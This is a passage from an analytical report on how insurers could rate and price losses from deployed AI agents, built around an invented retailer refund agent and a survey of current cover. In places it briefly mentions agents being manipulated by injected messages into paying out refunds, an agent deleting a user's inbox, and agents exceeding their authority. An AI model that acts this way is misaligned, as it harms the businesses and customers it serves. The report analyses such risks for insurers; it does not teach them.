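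This makes it hard to grade a company on patching. When an address vanishes, the owner may have switched the server off, moved it or put it behind a firewall. The typical address was visible on only five days, and 57% had no entry in the records that translate addresses back into names. Tool servers change just as fast, and 41.6% of those Padilla confirmed in one scan were gone three days later.

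The developer's own speed in fixing flaws is easier to observe when the code is public. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories published for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 by the middle of May and traced 472 of them to the code change that fixed the flaw. Anyone could use such records to estimate how long repairs take. The number of advisories is a poorer signal because it depends on whether anyone audits the software. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and unaudited software may have none even if it has flaws.

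For the retailer, the link between patching and care is even weaker. The software company updates the refund agent for all its customers at once, so a quick update isn't evidence of how careful the retailer is. And while a security patch usually makes a web server safer, a new model can make an agent misapply a policy that it applied correctly before.

### Incidents, complaints and lawsuits

Public reports are more direct evidence of actual harm than a scan is. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) drew on 162 Reddit posts and 180 reports on GitHub, where OpenClaw's developers keep its code, and identified 521 weaknesses in the agent. About 35% involved access, such as overly broad permissions. This approach works for popular open-source software whose users discuss it publicly. The customers of a retailer's refund agent have no such forum, and most wouldn't know which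 software they had been talking to.

News reports cover vivid incidents, such as the OpenClaw agent Li describes, which deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. These included Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields, and Manus, which had it in one. Researchers and journalists examine famous products most closely, so an agent with no reported problems may simply not have been examined.

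Lawsuits give more detail, including who deployed the system and what it allegedly did. In the case against Workday over its software for screening job applicants, a court let the claims go ahead in July 2024 and certified a nationwide collective action in May 2025. An annual insurance policy could expire before a case like this reveals much.

Complaints are also more likely to reveal wrongly refused refunds than overpayments, because a customer who gets $40 too much will probably keep quiet, so an agent with excellent reviews could still lose the retailer a lot of money.

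### How far the comparison with security ratings goes

| In cybersecurity | For an AI agent | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface, such as open ports | Tools and permissions | Yes as a cause of loss, since each extra power is another way to lose money. Poorly as an outside signal, since logins hide most tools and permissions are internal settings. |
| Patching cadence | Speed of updates | Partly for agents that a company runs itself. Hardly for agents that the developer updates for everyone. |
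| Company size | Number and value of the agent's actions | Yes as a cause of loss. But anyone can look up many companies' revenue, while the agent's actions are recorded in private logs. |
| Past breaches | Public incidents and complaints | Partly. Famous products attract more reports, and small losses attract almost none. |

Size deserves the most attention because revenue predicted cyber claims better than anything in the scans, and outsiders cannot see the equivalent measure for agents.

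Other important facts are hidden too. The retailer's instructions might tell the agent to refund when in doubt, to keep customers happy. An employee might check every large refund carefully or approve them all without reading them. The logs would show how many mistakes the agent has made and how long the retailer took to notice. It also matters whether a payment can be undone, because the retailer can cancel store credit that a fraudster hasn't spent but may never recover cash.

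### Two refund agents

Suppose two retailers sell cameras for about $5,000 each. They use the same refund agent, on the same model, with the same chat window and the same answers to questions about returns. One retailer caps the agent's refunds at $50 per order, and the other sets no cap.

Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance that fraudsters discover a message that persuades the agent to refund as much as it can. They buy cameras, keep them, and obtain 200 refunds before the retailer stops them. With these invented figures, the losses are:

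| | Capped at $50 | No cap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the fraud happens | 200 × $50 = $10,000 | 200 × $5,000 = $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $100 | $10,000 |
| Insurer's expected payment with a $10,000 deductible | $0 | $9,900 |

The retailer without a cap has 100 times the expected loss of the one with a cap, but the two are the same in everything an outsider would ordinarily check. By comparison, companies in Bitsight's worst rating band had incidents 4.8 times as often as those in its best.

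If the insurer charged both retailers the average expected loss of $5,050, before expenses, the capped retailer would pay about 50 times its own expected loss. Adverse selection would then probably leave the insurer with only the uncapped retailer, at half the premium needed to cover that retailer's expected loss.

A test shopper could learn something about an agent's refund cap by returning purchases. If the shopper returns a $60 camera strap and the agent refunds the full price, the cap can't be $50 unless an employee approved the refund out of sight. But the cap could be $100, or there could be none. Refusals are just as ambiguous, because the agent may have hit its cap or found the request unconvincing. To find a high cap this way, the insurer would have to buy and return expensive cameras at every retailer whose risk it wanted to price.

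### Making inside evidence easier to check

The retailer could tell the insurer about its cap in a questionnaire, but such answers can be wrong or out of date. Several technical measures could help. All of them need cooperation from the retailer or its suppliers, so they still produce inside evidence, though a third party can verify it.

A digital signature is one such measure. The signer uses a private key to mark a statement, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests to websites, so a site can confirm that a request came from that agent. It was the only one of the 30 agents in the index that did this. Seven published stable identifiers that websites can check, and six presented themselves as ordinary browsers.

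A signed statement can still be false. If the retailer falsely states in a signed document that it caps refunds at $50, the insurer has good evidence for a later dispute but has still set the wrong price. A statement from whoever enforces the cap would be more reliable. For example, the company that processes the retailer's card payments could reject every refund above $50 and sign a record of that rule. The cap would then hold even if the agent made a mistake.

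An identity record for each agent would connect such statements to the right system. It could list the deployer, the developer, the model version and the actions the agent may take, with a date for every change. This would help with the attribution problem in network scans and show whether the retailer had raised its cap after buying the policy. Sohail suggests a transparency log for tool servers, in which operators can add entries but can't secretly change old ones. Such a log could let outsiders assess a server's safety without logging in.

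Shared telemetry (regular data from the running agent) would fill the largest gap. The retailer or the software company could send the insurer the number and value of refunds each week, the share that employees rejected and the number later reversed. The insurer could then charge by usage instead of guessing from revenue. Trout and colleagues list monitoring and incident data collection among eight components that insurers need to cover agents at scale. But retailers may hesitate to share this data if they expect a bad week to raise their premium.

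Verifiable disclosure could also let an insurer learn from a retailer's silence. If retailers with a $50 cap can prove it cheaply, they have good reason to, and the insurer can raise the price for everyone else. Retailers with a $100 cap then want to prove theirs, and so on, until the silent ones are mostly those with high caps or none. This fails if proof is expensive, because a small retailer with a sensible cap would stay silent and look the same as a reckless one.

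Few retailers would want to publish their exact cap, since a fraudster would then know how much to ask for. They could send the signed record to the insurer alone, or have the payment company certify only that the cap is below $100.

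## Whether agent loss records can validate a rating

Suppose a rating firm starts to grade retailers' refund agents from outside. To test whether the grades predict losses, an insurer would record each retailer's grade on the day its policy begins, keep the grading formula fixed, and count the losses that follow. It would need to know how many retailers had each grade, including those that never claimed, and roughly how much work each agent did. It would then repeat the comparison on retailers whose data had not been used to design the formula. The grades would also have to predict losses better than revenue and industry do, as in the claims studies of security ratings.

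The insurer would have to save the signals as it collects them. Web archives keep some old pages, but nobody can question last year's version of a chat agent once its developer has replaced the model. Losses also take time to appear. Trout and colleagues note that many AI lawsuits settle out of court and others end months or years after the incident. The insurer therefore might not know the full cost of a 2026 policy until 2028 or later.

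### The records that exist

Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which brokers' deployer clients barely register. The figures come from *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published in September 2026. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, gives the breakdown:

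| Record | Total | Largest category | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public generative AI incidents | 713 | 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes | 114 |
| Generative AI lawsuits | 249 | 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models | 99 |

Neither large category resembles a refund agent misreading the returns policy. The remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits cover every industry and every use of generative AI, so probably few of them involve a business whose agent made a costly mistake.

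Even the number of lawsuits is uncertain. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports more than 700 generative AI suits in the United States between 2020 and 2025. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 consumer suits in 2025 alone. These counts probably use different definitions of an AI lawsuit.

Some signs suggest that deployers are losing money. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that underwriters who insure lawyers against professional mistakes see rising losses as the profession adopts AI. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had suffered losses or made claims because of AI-related risks. Insurance covered just over half of those losses in full and 44% in part.

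An insurer can't turn "one in five" into a claim rate without knowing how many clients each professional has. If a fifth of those surveyed each knew of one loss, the rate would be 0.04% if every professional had 500 clients, but 1% if they had 20. "AI-related risks" also includes losses at companies that may not use AI at all, such as when a criminal uses a deepfake to trick an employee into sending money. Gallagher's own specialist says it can be hard to attribute a loss to AI when AI was only part of the cause.

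Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, reviewed 357 public incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She judged whether a standard cyber control, such as patching or multi-factor authentication, would plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in each. She found no such control for 329 of them (92%), and judged that the usual controls would have helped only partly in the other 28. One of her examples is a made-up legal citation, which can do damage without anyone breaking in.

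The 92% figure comes from incidents that became public. If her sample resembled RAND's, many of them were deepfakes, which a company can't prevent by patching, so the share could be quite different among the losses that deployers bring to their insurers. Her finding is also about whether patching prevents incidents. It gives insurers a good reason not to rely on patching as a condition of cover for an agent, but it doesn't show whether retailers that patch slowly also supervise their agents badly.

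### The missing denominator

Incident databases count events. To get a rate, an insurer must divide the number of events by the number of deployments, and no public database records that. The number of reports also depends on publicity:

reported incidents = deployments × incidents per deployment × share of incidents that become public

The databases supply only the left-hand side. This invented comparison of two refund agents shows how far wrong a simple count can go:

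| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents in a year | 12 | 3 |
| Businesses that use the agent | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Reported incidents per business | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Share of incidents that become public | 50% | 10% |
| Actual incidents per business | 0.04% | 1% |

Agent A has four times as many reports as agent B, but a business that uses agent B is 25 times as likely to have an incident.

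The creators of these databases had another purpose. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, presents it as a way for people who build and deploy AI to learn what can go wrong, and one vivid case is enough for that. AIAAIC, another collection, defines an incident as an event "that becomes public", which leaves out losses that businesses keep private. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limits of research that uses such collections, and *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that developers and users report too little.

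Even the business that suffers a failure sometimes doesn't notice it. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results. A retailer whose agent overpays thousands of customers by a few dollars each may never find out.

For these reasons, a growing database doesn't show that agents are becoming more dangerous. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). That number would rise if agents failed more often, but also if more businesses used them or more journalists wrote about them. In the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks media reports, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share mostly measures what journalists choose to write about.

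Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tried a better denominator. It built one index of AI incidents from public databases, lawsuits and developers' disclosures, and another of AI usage from message counts, business spending and the volume of text that models processed. Between 2023 and 2025 incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year. After two years the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to

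(1 + 1)² / (1 + 3.5)² = 4 / 20.25 ≈ 0.20

of its starting value, a drop of about 80%. The result survived the company's sensitivity checks, but Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. The incident index also mixes very different harms. At best the ratio shows a direction. It can't give the claim rate for refund agents, and it has nothing that would separate one retailer from another.

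### How many losses a test needs

With a proper denominator, the insurer could calculate how much data it needs. Suppose it splits the retailers into two equal groups by grade and wants to detect that the worse group has twice the loss rate of the better one. By convention, researchers ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of insured-years in each group, where one insured-year is one retailer covered for one year, is then about

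n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly loss rates of the two groups, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power and a 5% significance level. Nobody knows the average loss rate for agents. Suppose it were 2.35%, the rate for cyber incidents in Marsh McLennan's study of Bitsight. If one group's rate were double the other's, the rates would be 1.57% and 3.13%, and the insurer would need about 1,500 insured-years per group. With an average of 0.2%, it would need about 17,600.

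| Relative risk between the groups | Insured-years per group at an average loss rate of 2.35% | At 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4,100 | 49,000 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 17,600 |
| 3 | 650 | 7,800 |

The number of losses matters more than the number of policies. To detect a doubling, the insurer needs about 70 losses in total at either rate, but it needs far more retailers to reach that total when losses are rare. A weak signal is also much harder to test. In the earlier example, careless retailers claimed three times as often as careful ones, but a signal that sorted 70% of them correctly had a relative risk of only 1.5. Testing that signal would take about six times as much data as testing a perfect one.

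All these numbers are minimums. They hold only if losses happen independently, and they cover only how often losses occur. Testing whether a grade predicts the size of losses would require larger numbers.

An insurer with 1,000 retailers, 500 in each group, would need almost three years to detect a doubling at the higher loss rate and about 35 years at the lower one. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing an agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars. Agents could therefore go through four cycles before even the faster test finished. To finish the test within one cycle, the insurer would need about 4,400 retailers at the higher rate or 53,000 at the lower one.

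Old loss data can still be useful after a new model arrives. The new model could halve every retailer's losses while careless retailers still lose twice as much as careful ones. The insurer would need to lower its prices overall, but its grades would still rank retailers correctly. Signals about the deployer's habits probably stay useful longer than signals about the model, since people and procedures tend to change slowly. An insurer could test this by checking whether grades recorded under one model still predict losses under the next.

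Insurers have sometimes priced well with very little loss data. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers in the early decades of commercial nuclear power estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. A later study found this to be about the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years. Such an estimate sets the general level of premiums but is much too coarse to show that one retailer is twice as risky as another.

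### Test scores instead of losses

Developers and researchers can test a model on the day it comes out, long before anyone files an insurance claim. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use these test scores in pricing as a stand-in for actuarial data.

For small, frequent mistakes this could work without any claims history. If a realistic test shows that the refund agent wrongly grants 0.2% of requests, the retailer handles 50,000 requests a year, and the average mistake costs $40, the expected loss is

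0.002 × 50,000 × $40 = $4,000 a year

With a $10,000 deductible on each loss, the insurer would pay for none of these mistakes. It would pay for rare, expensive failures, such as a $1 million fraud against an agent with no refund cap. An average score contains little information about such failures.

General benchmarks are an even poorer guide. Trout and colleagues call them imperfect proxies for reliability, and cite experiments in which models' capabilities improved faster than their consistency and predictability. A new model could therefore score higher than the old one and still fail in unexpected ways. A retailer's losses also depend on what the agent is allowed to do and how employees check its work, which a benchmark of the model doesn't measure.

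Models of similar ability can also carry different legal risks. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' leading models, which were comparable in capability and age. The results varied widely, apparently because the companies had built different safeguards. A test for a particular kind of loss is therefore likely to be more useful than a general score. But retailers that use the same model would all share its score, so the insurer would need to test each retailer's own agent, with its instructions and limits in place.

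Insurers don't yet have enough settled agent claims to check test scores against real losses, so for now anyone who prices agents from those scores is assuming that worse scores lead to higher losses. Safety researchers could check car crash ratings against injuries on real roads, and they knew how many miles Americans drove. Those ratings show that tests can be useful. In the United States, the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout and colleagues credit much of this to design changes prompted by an insurer-funded institute's crash ratings.

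### Pooled claims, near misses and trials

Insurers could reach 70 losses sooner if they combined their records. Anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers did something like this after premiums rose in the 1970s. In their Closed Claims Project, they collected confidential claims files, worked out what had gone wrong and published better practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that the project is widely seen as a major cause of the fall, though medicine was improving in other ways too.

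Claims files were enough for the doctors because they wanted to know how patients came to harm. To validate a rating, the pool would also need records of customers who didn't claim, each customer's earlier signals and some measure of agent use. Trout and colleagues list the fields that a shared database of agent incidents should contain, including the type of system, the estimated loss, the root cause and the agent's logs. None of these fields records how often the agent was used, although Trout and colleagues suggest elsewhere that insurers work with model providers to track this.

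Insurers may not want to share their loss data. In cyber insurance, the major insurers didn't set up a joint data organisation, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout and colleagues expect sharing to be easier for agents, because data on error rates can't help attackers or identify individuals, and because loss data loses its value within months, so insurers have less reason to guard it. But if only the newest data is useful, an insurer might guard that data more closely. Trout and colleagues' own company is a new entrant, which would probably gain more from a shared pool than an insurer with a long record of its own.

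Near misses are far more common than losses. Trout and colleagues want NIST, the US standards agency, to run a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme like the one NASA runs for aviation, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. The voluntary scheme could reveal new kinds of failure quickly, but it couldn't validate a rating because nobody can match an anonymous report to a company's earlier grade. If the reports named companies, careful ones might look worse than careless ones because they notice more near misses and are more willing to report them.

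The retailer's own logs would be more useful. Each refund that the agent proposes and an employee rejects is a near miss with a recorded date and value. Because the total number of requests is also known, an insurer could compare rejection rates between well-graded and badly graded retailers within weeks. It would also have to check a sample of approved refunds, because an employee who approves everything leaves no rejections in the log, even when the agent makes mistakes.

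Controlled trials can also be quick if they count mistakes instead of claims. The software company behind the refund agent could add a second program that compares each refund with the published policy, and switch it on for a random half of requests. If the average error rate were 0.2% and the program halved it, the company would need the same 17,600 cases per group as before, but in refund requests instead of insured-years. Ten retailers with 50,000 requests a year each would supply enough for both groups in under four weeks, though someone would still have to work out which refunds were wrong.

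If the trial succeeded, an insurer would have good reason to require the second program for cover. It would know much less about how the program would affect its own payments, since a program that catches misread policies may do nothing against a fraudster who sends back an empty box. The insurer would still have to compare mistakes with claims as the claims came in.

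## How insurers now price and restrict cover for AI agents

Some insurers already sell cover for AI agents, without waiting for the loss records that would validate a rating. They rely on other evidence:

| Approach | Companies | Evidence available to the insurer | Could an outsider gather it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and testing | AIUC | Controls, logs and simulated attacks on the agent | No, but certificates can be public |
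| Lawsuit records | Testudo | Court cases, new regulation and incidents | Mostly |
| Cyber data | Cowbell | Security data on each customer | Partly |
| Live monitoring | Harbor | The agent's decisions as it makes them | No |
| Performance cover | Munich Re, Armilla | How well the system performs | Only with thousands of tests |

Other insurers exclude AI from their policies or leave it unmentioned.

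### An audit, then a policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces that month's edition of the standard. That edition has 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

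Before AIUC certifies an agent, an outside auditor checks the company's controls. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says this includes the code, configuration and logs of the live system. AIUC then tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts, reviews all the results and decides whether to issue a certificate. The standard calls for outside tests at least every three months for false statements, unauthorised actions and several other failures.

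AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company would show which payment tools the agent may use, what limits apply to each transaction, and what the agent has done with those tools. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplemental control, so a retailer with a refund limit could probably pass even if no employee checks large refunds.

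The standard calls for a cap on transactions but doesn't set the amount. A camera shop with a $50 cap could therefore hold the same certificate as one with a $5,000 cap, though a fraud could cost the second shop a hundred times as much. An insurer can see the difference in the audit file but not in the certificate.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The July 2026 edition includes two requirements for agents that write code. One covers keeping passwords and access keys out of the agent's code and logs. The other covers avoiding common security flaws in that code, for example by checking that a software package exists before recommending it. Frequent revision helps the standard keep up with new attacks, but it makes the certificate harder to validate, because a loss in 2027 may involve an agent certified under an edition that AIUC has since replaced.

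In February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice agents, announced the first policy based on an AIUC-1 certificate. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but it doesn't say how many they failed. It also doesn't identify the insurer or give the policy's limit or premium.

That is about 417 tests per category. Even if the agents passed every one, the true failure rate in a category could be as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence. In 50,000 conversations, that rate would produce about 360 failures. Real customers are mostly easier to handle than adversarial testers, so the actual number would probably be lower.

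The agent that AIUC tests also differs from the agents that businesses run. ElevenLabs' customers have deployed more than three million voice agents, each with its own instructions and permissions. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate does not show whether a particular customer has set up its agent properly. ElevenLabs says that agents on its platform begin as much as 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer finished the rest in four weeks.

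AIUC intends test results to affect the terms of cover. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared certification to airbags and anti-lock brakes, which earn drivers a better rate, according to Fortune (2025). Why You Should Join, a promotional newsletter about start-ups, says that safer systems get better terms and that riskier ones must fix their problems before they can get cover. The policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Premiums are much harder to find than limits, so an outsider can't tell how large a discount a good test result earns.

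An AIUC-1 certificate can serve as an outside-in signal, because the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets certified companies display the mark in its public registry. But the standard may weaken other outside-in signals. Under two of its requirements, companies should limit what they publish about their systems' configuration and performance, and should block outsiders who probe their agents with large numbers of queries. These are sensible defences against attackers, but they would also hinder a rating firm or an insurer's test shopper.

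### Prices from court records

Testudo, a start-up that went through an accelerator at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, relies mainly on public information. Its platform gathers data on lawsuits, regulatory developments and incidents involving AI, according to Reinsurance News. Anyone could collect most of this without a customer's help, so Testudo's approach is the closest of the five to pricing from outside.

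Testudo is a managing general agent, a firm that sells and manages policies on behalf of the insurers that carry the risk. Its policy covers claims by third parties over what a company's AI produces, including legal costs. It would not ordinarily repay a retailer whose agent refunded customers too much. Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's* reports that Testudo launched with limits of up to $8.5 million for US companies. FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m* reports a later increase, when the insurers Atrium and QBE joined its backers.

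Lawsuit counts could help insurers set the overall level of premiums, which security scans can't do, but the trend in lawsuits is hard to measure. Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025) reports Testudo's finding that companies faced 23% more generative AI lawsuits in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. When Testudo included April, the increase was 81%. If April 2024 was an average month, April 2025 must have had about three and a half times as many new cases as April 2024. Atrium cites a later Testudo figure of 137% growth in a year. An insurer that had planned for 23% growth would have faced nearly twice as many lawsuits as it expected (2.37 / 1.23 = 1.9).

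Testudo puts the median payment in a settled AI lawsuit at about $4 million. To set a premium, an insurer also needs to know how likely a given customer is to have to make such a payment. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected annual loss is $400, but if it is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $4,000. Insurers can't calculate that chance from court records because the records, like incident databases, don't count deployments. Most retailers have also never faced an AI lawsuit, so insurers can't use court records to tell careful retailers from careless ones.

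### A cyber insurer's policy for agents

Cowbell insures small and medium-sized companies against cyberattacks. In November 2026 it announced a separate policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (*Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The policy covers both a company's own losses and claims from others, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). It pays after an "AI Incident", such as when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, leaks data, gives inaccurate answers or is manipulated by an attacker.

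That definition covers most of the ways the refund agent could fail. If the agent paid out $1,000 without the employee's approval, the retailer could point to its written $200 limit. A retailer that had set no limit would have to rely on another part of the definition, such as manipulation. The retailer's internal rules thus help to decide what counts as an incident, and an insurer that didn't ask for them before setting the premium might not see them until a claim arrived.

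*Cowbell Wants The Cyber Policy Out Of The Drawer* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cowbell already holds data on its cyber customers, including risk ratings, security findings and signs that their data is circulating on the dark web. Cowbell could add facts about AI agents to these ratings, such as whether an agent can make payments. It isn't clear how far it does so, or how much the existing security data affects the price of the new policy. That data is more relevant to break-ins through an agent's software than to mistakes by the agent, such as misreading a returns policy.

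This approach is attractive because it costs little. Cowbell's co-founder describes a typical customer as a manufacturer with 40 employees and no security specialist. Such a company probably won't pay for a full audit of its agent, so the insurer has to price the policy from data it can collect cheaply.

Cowbell sells the policy on a non-admitted basis, which generally gives an insurer more freedom to set its rates and wording. But if the insurer fails, a state guarantee fund usually won't pay the customer's claims.

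### Watching the agent while it works

When a retailer makes a change, a fraudster can exploit it the same day, long before the next quarterly test. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that announced $10 million of funding in October 2026, monitors agents continuously. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor lists every agent a company runs, measures each one's risk, and measures it again whenever the agent's model, tools or data change. It also checks each decision against the company's own rules and blocks any that break them. Harbor then insures the remaining risk.

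Harbor's approach relies almost entirely on inside evidence, and it addresses moral hazard more directly than the other approaches. If the retailer bought a policy and then gave its agent a new payment tool, Harbor would measure the risk again. Harbor's software could also prevent losses, because it can stop a $1,000 refund before the money leaves.

But the software enforces whatever rules the company has written. If the camera shop allows unlimited refunds, a $5,000 refund to a fraudster may not break any rules. Harbor would have to catch the missing limit in its separate measurement of risk, and the premium or terms would have to reflect it.

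### Cover for poor performance

Insurance Journal lists Munich Re's aiSure, Armilla and AXA XL among the sellers of cover for AI systems that underperform or produce false information. This cover can be a performance guarantee, in which the developer promises a measurable result and the insurer pays if the system falls short.

As an invented example, suppose the software company promises that its refund agent will wrongly grant no more than 0.2% of requests. At that rate, a retailer with 50,000 requests a year would see about 100 mistakes, and chance would keep the count between about 80 and 120 in most years. If the insurer pays $40 for each mistake beyond 150, it will almost never pay unless the agent has become worse. If the error rate rises to 0.5%, the agent will make 250 mistakes and the insurer will owe $4,000.

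An insurer can price this guarantee from a measured error rate if it has the retailer's logs and someone to check a sample of refunds. An outsider would need about 2,400 test requests to tell a 0.2% error rate from a 0.5% one with reasonable confidence.

The same guarantee would cover almost none of the loss from a rare fraud. If fraudsters obtained 200 refunds on $5,000 cameras in addition to the usual 100 mistakes, the retailer would lose $1 million on the cameras, but the insurer would pay only $6,000, for 150 of the 300 errors.

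### Who loses if the standard is lax

AIUC writes its standard, accredits the auditors, runs the recurring tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for companies that pass. If it profits from each certificate and policy, it has a reason to make the standard easy to pass. Other schemes divide these jobs. Accredited bodies certify companies against ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs SOC 2, a common security audit. AIUC's auditors are outside firms with reputations to protect, but they depend on AIUC for their accreditation. Schellman, the first of them, says its audits work alongside AIUC's technical evaluations.

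AIUC has disclosed part of this conflict. It told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, but did not mention its interest in selling insurance. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers could spread false confidence.

The usual reply is that an insurer with a lax standard will lose money on claims. Harbor makes this argument for its own product, saying that an insurer that pays for losses has a strong incentive to measure the risk rigorously. The argument is persuasive if the company that certifies the agent also pays for most of the losses, but much less persuasive if another insurer pays.

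An invented example shows how much this matters. An applicant should fail certification because its expected claims are $150,000 a year and the premium is only $100,000. The certifying company would earn $20,000 for the certificate. It keeps a share r of the premium and the claims, passes the rest to another insurer, and earns a 15% commission on the premium it passes on. Ignoring its costs, its expected gain from certifying the applicant is

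$20,000 + (1 − r) × $15,000 + r × ($100,000 − $150,000) = $35,000 − r × $65,000

If the company carries none of the risk, it gains $35,000 by certifying an applicant that should have failed. It loses money by doing so only if it carries more than about 54% of the risk.

Other insurers appear to carry at least part of AIUC's risk. Coverager reports AIUC's claim that "the world's most trusted insurers" back its policies, and Kvist says in the ElevenLabs announcement that "leading insurers" offer the cover. Neither account gives the share of a loss that AIUC would pay itself, so for now the reply is a weak defence of AIUC's standard.

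The insurers behind the policies have their own reasons to be careful. They can read the audit files, have someone else repeat a sample of the tests, or pay AIUC a higher commission when claims are low. They can also stop backing the policies, but losses may take years to appear, and AIUC would have earned its fees by then.

Harbor plans to put its own money behind the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If it does, its argument applies better to Harbor than to a company that passes the risk on. But ten frauds of $1 million would use up all $10 million of its funding, even if it spent nothing on staff. To insure many large companies, it would need other insurers' capital, and then it would face the same conflict.

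Even an insurer that paid every claim would care mainly about the losses it insures, so it would have little financial reason to test for harm to people who never make a claim, or for losses far above the policy limit.

### Exclusions and silence

ISO, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. It released exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, which Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* had described beforehand. They are for general liability policies, which cover claims such as injury, property damage and defamation. These policies probably wouldn't have covered the retailer's mistaken refunds anyway, so the exclusions matter more if the agent defames a customer. Atrium says exclusions based on Verisk's wording are becoming more common.

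Some insurers have gone further. Berkley has added "Absolute AI Exclusions" to policies that cover professional mistakes, company directors and managers of benefit plans, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May. These exclude any claim that involves the use, development or deployment of AI. Taken literally, they could leave a software company without cover for an ordinary bug if a programmer had used an AI assistant. Insurers and customers will probably go to court over how much AI a claim must involve for the exclusion to apply.

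Most exposure to agents is still in policies that don't mention AI, and Trout and colleagues describe this risk as largely unpriced. A retailer whose agent can issue refunds without a cap may therefore pay the same premium as a retailer with no agent. Testudo's chief executive, whose company sells an alternative, told S&P Global that insurers are paying claims for a risk they don't really understand. Others in the market are worried too. According to Insurance Journal, the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing the wording of their cyber policies. One difficulty is whether an autonomous agent can count as an attacker.

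An exclusion is some evidence that an insurer doesn't trust the signals it has. If it could easily tell the camera shop with a $50 cap from the one with no cap, it could offer each a suitable price. Otherwise, it must either charge a price that drives away the careful shop or refuse cover.

But insurers have other reasons to exclude AI, and better signals would not remove all of them. Harbor says insurers lack the claims history to price the risk. A signal that only ranks retailers can't replace that history. An insurer may also worry that one faulty model could cause claims from many customers at once, or that a court will read old policy wording in an unexpected way. In a general liability policy, the AI risk may account for too little of the premium to justify examining each customer's agents.

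Some insurers may want to move the risk into a policy that charges for it. QBE is reviewing its own cyber wording but also backs Testudo's cover, so an insurer that is cautious about AI in one policy may still insure it through another.

The evidence an insurer accepts in return for cover shows more about which signals it trusts. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that some insurers are considering basing cover on how well a company manages its AI, and pricing it according to the company's controls. An insurer would have to learn about most of those controls from the company itself.

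## How regulators could use the same signals

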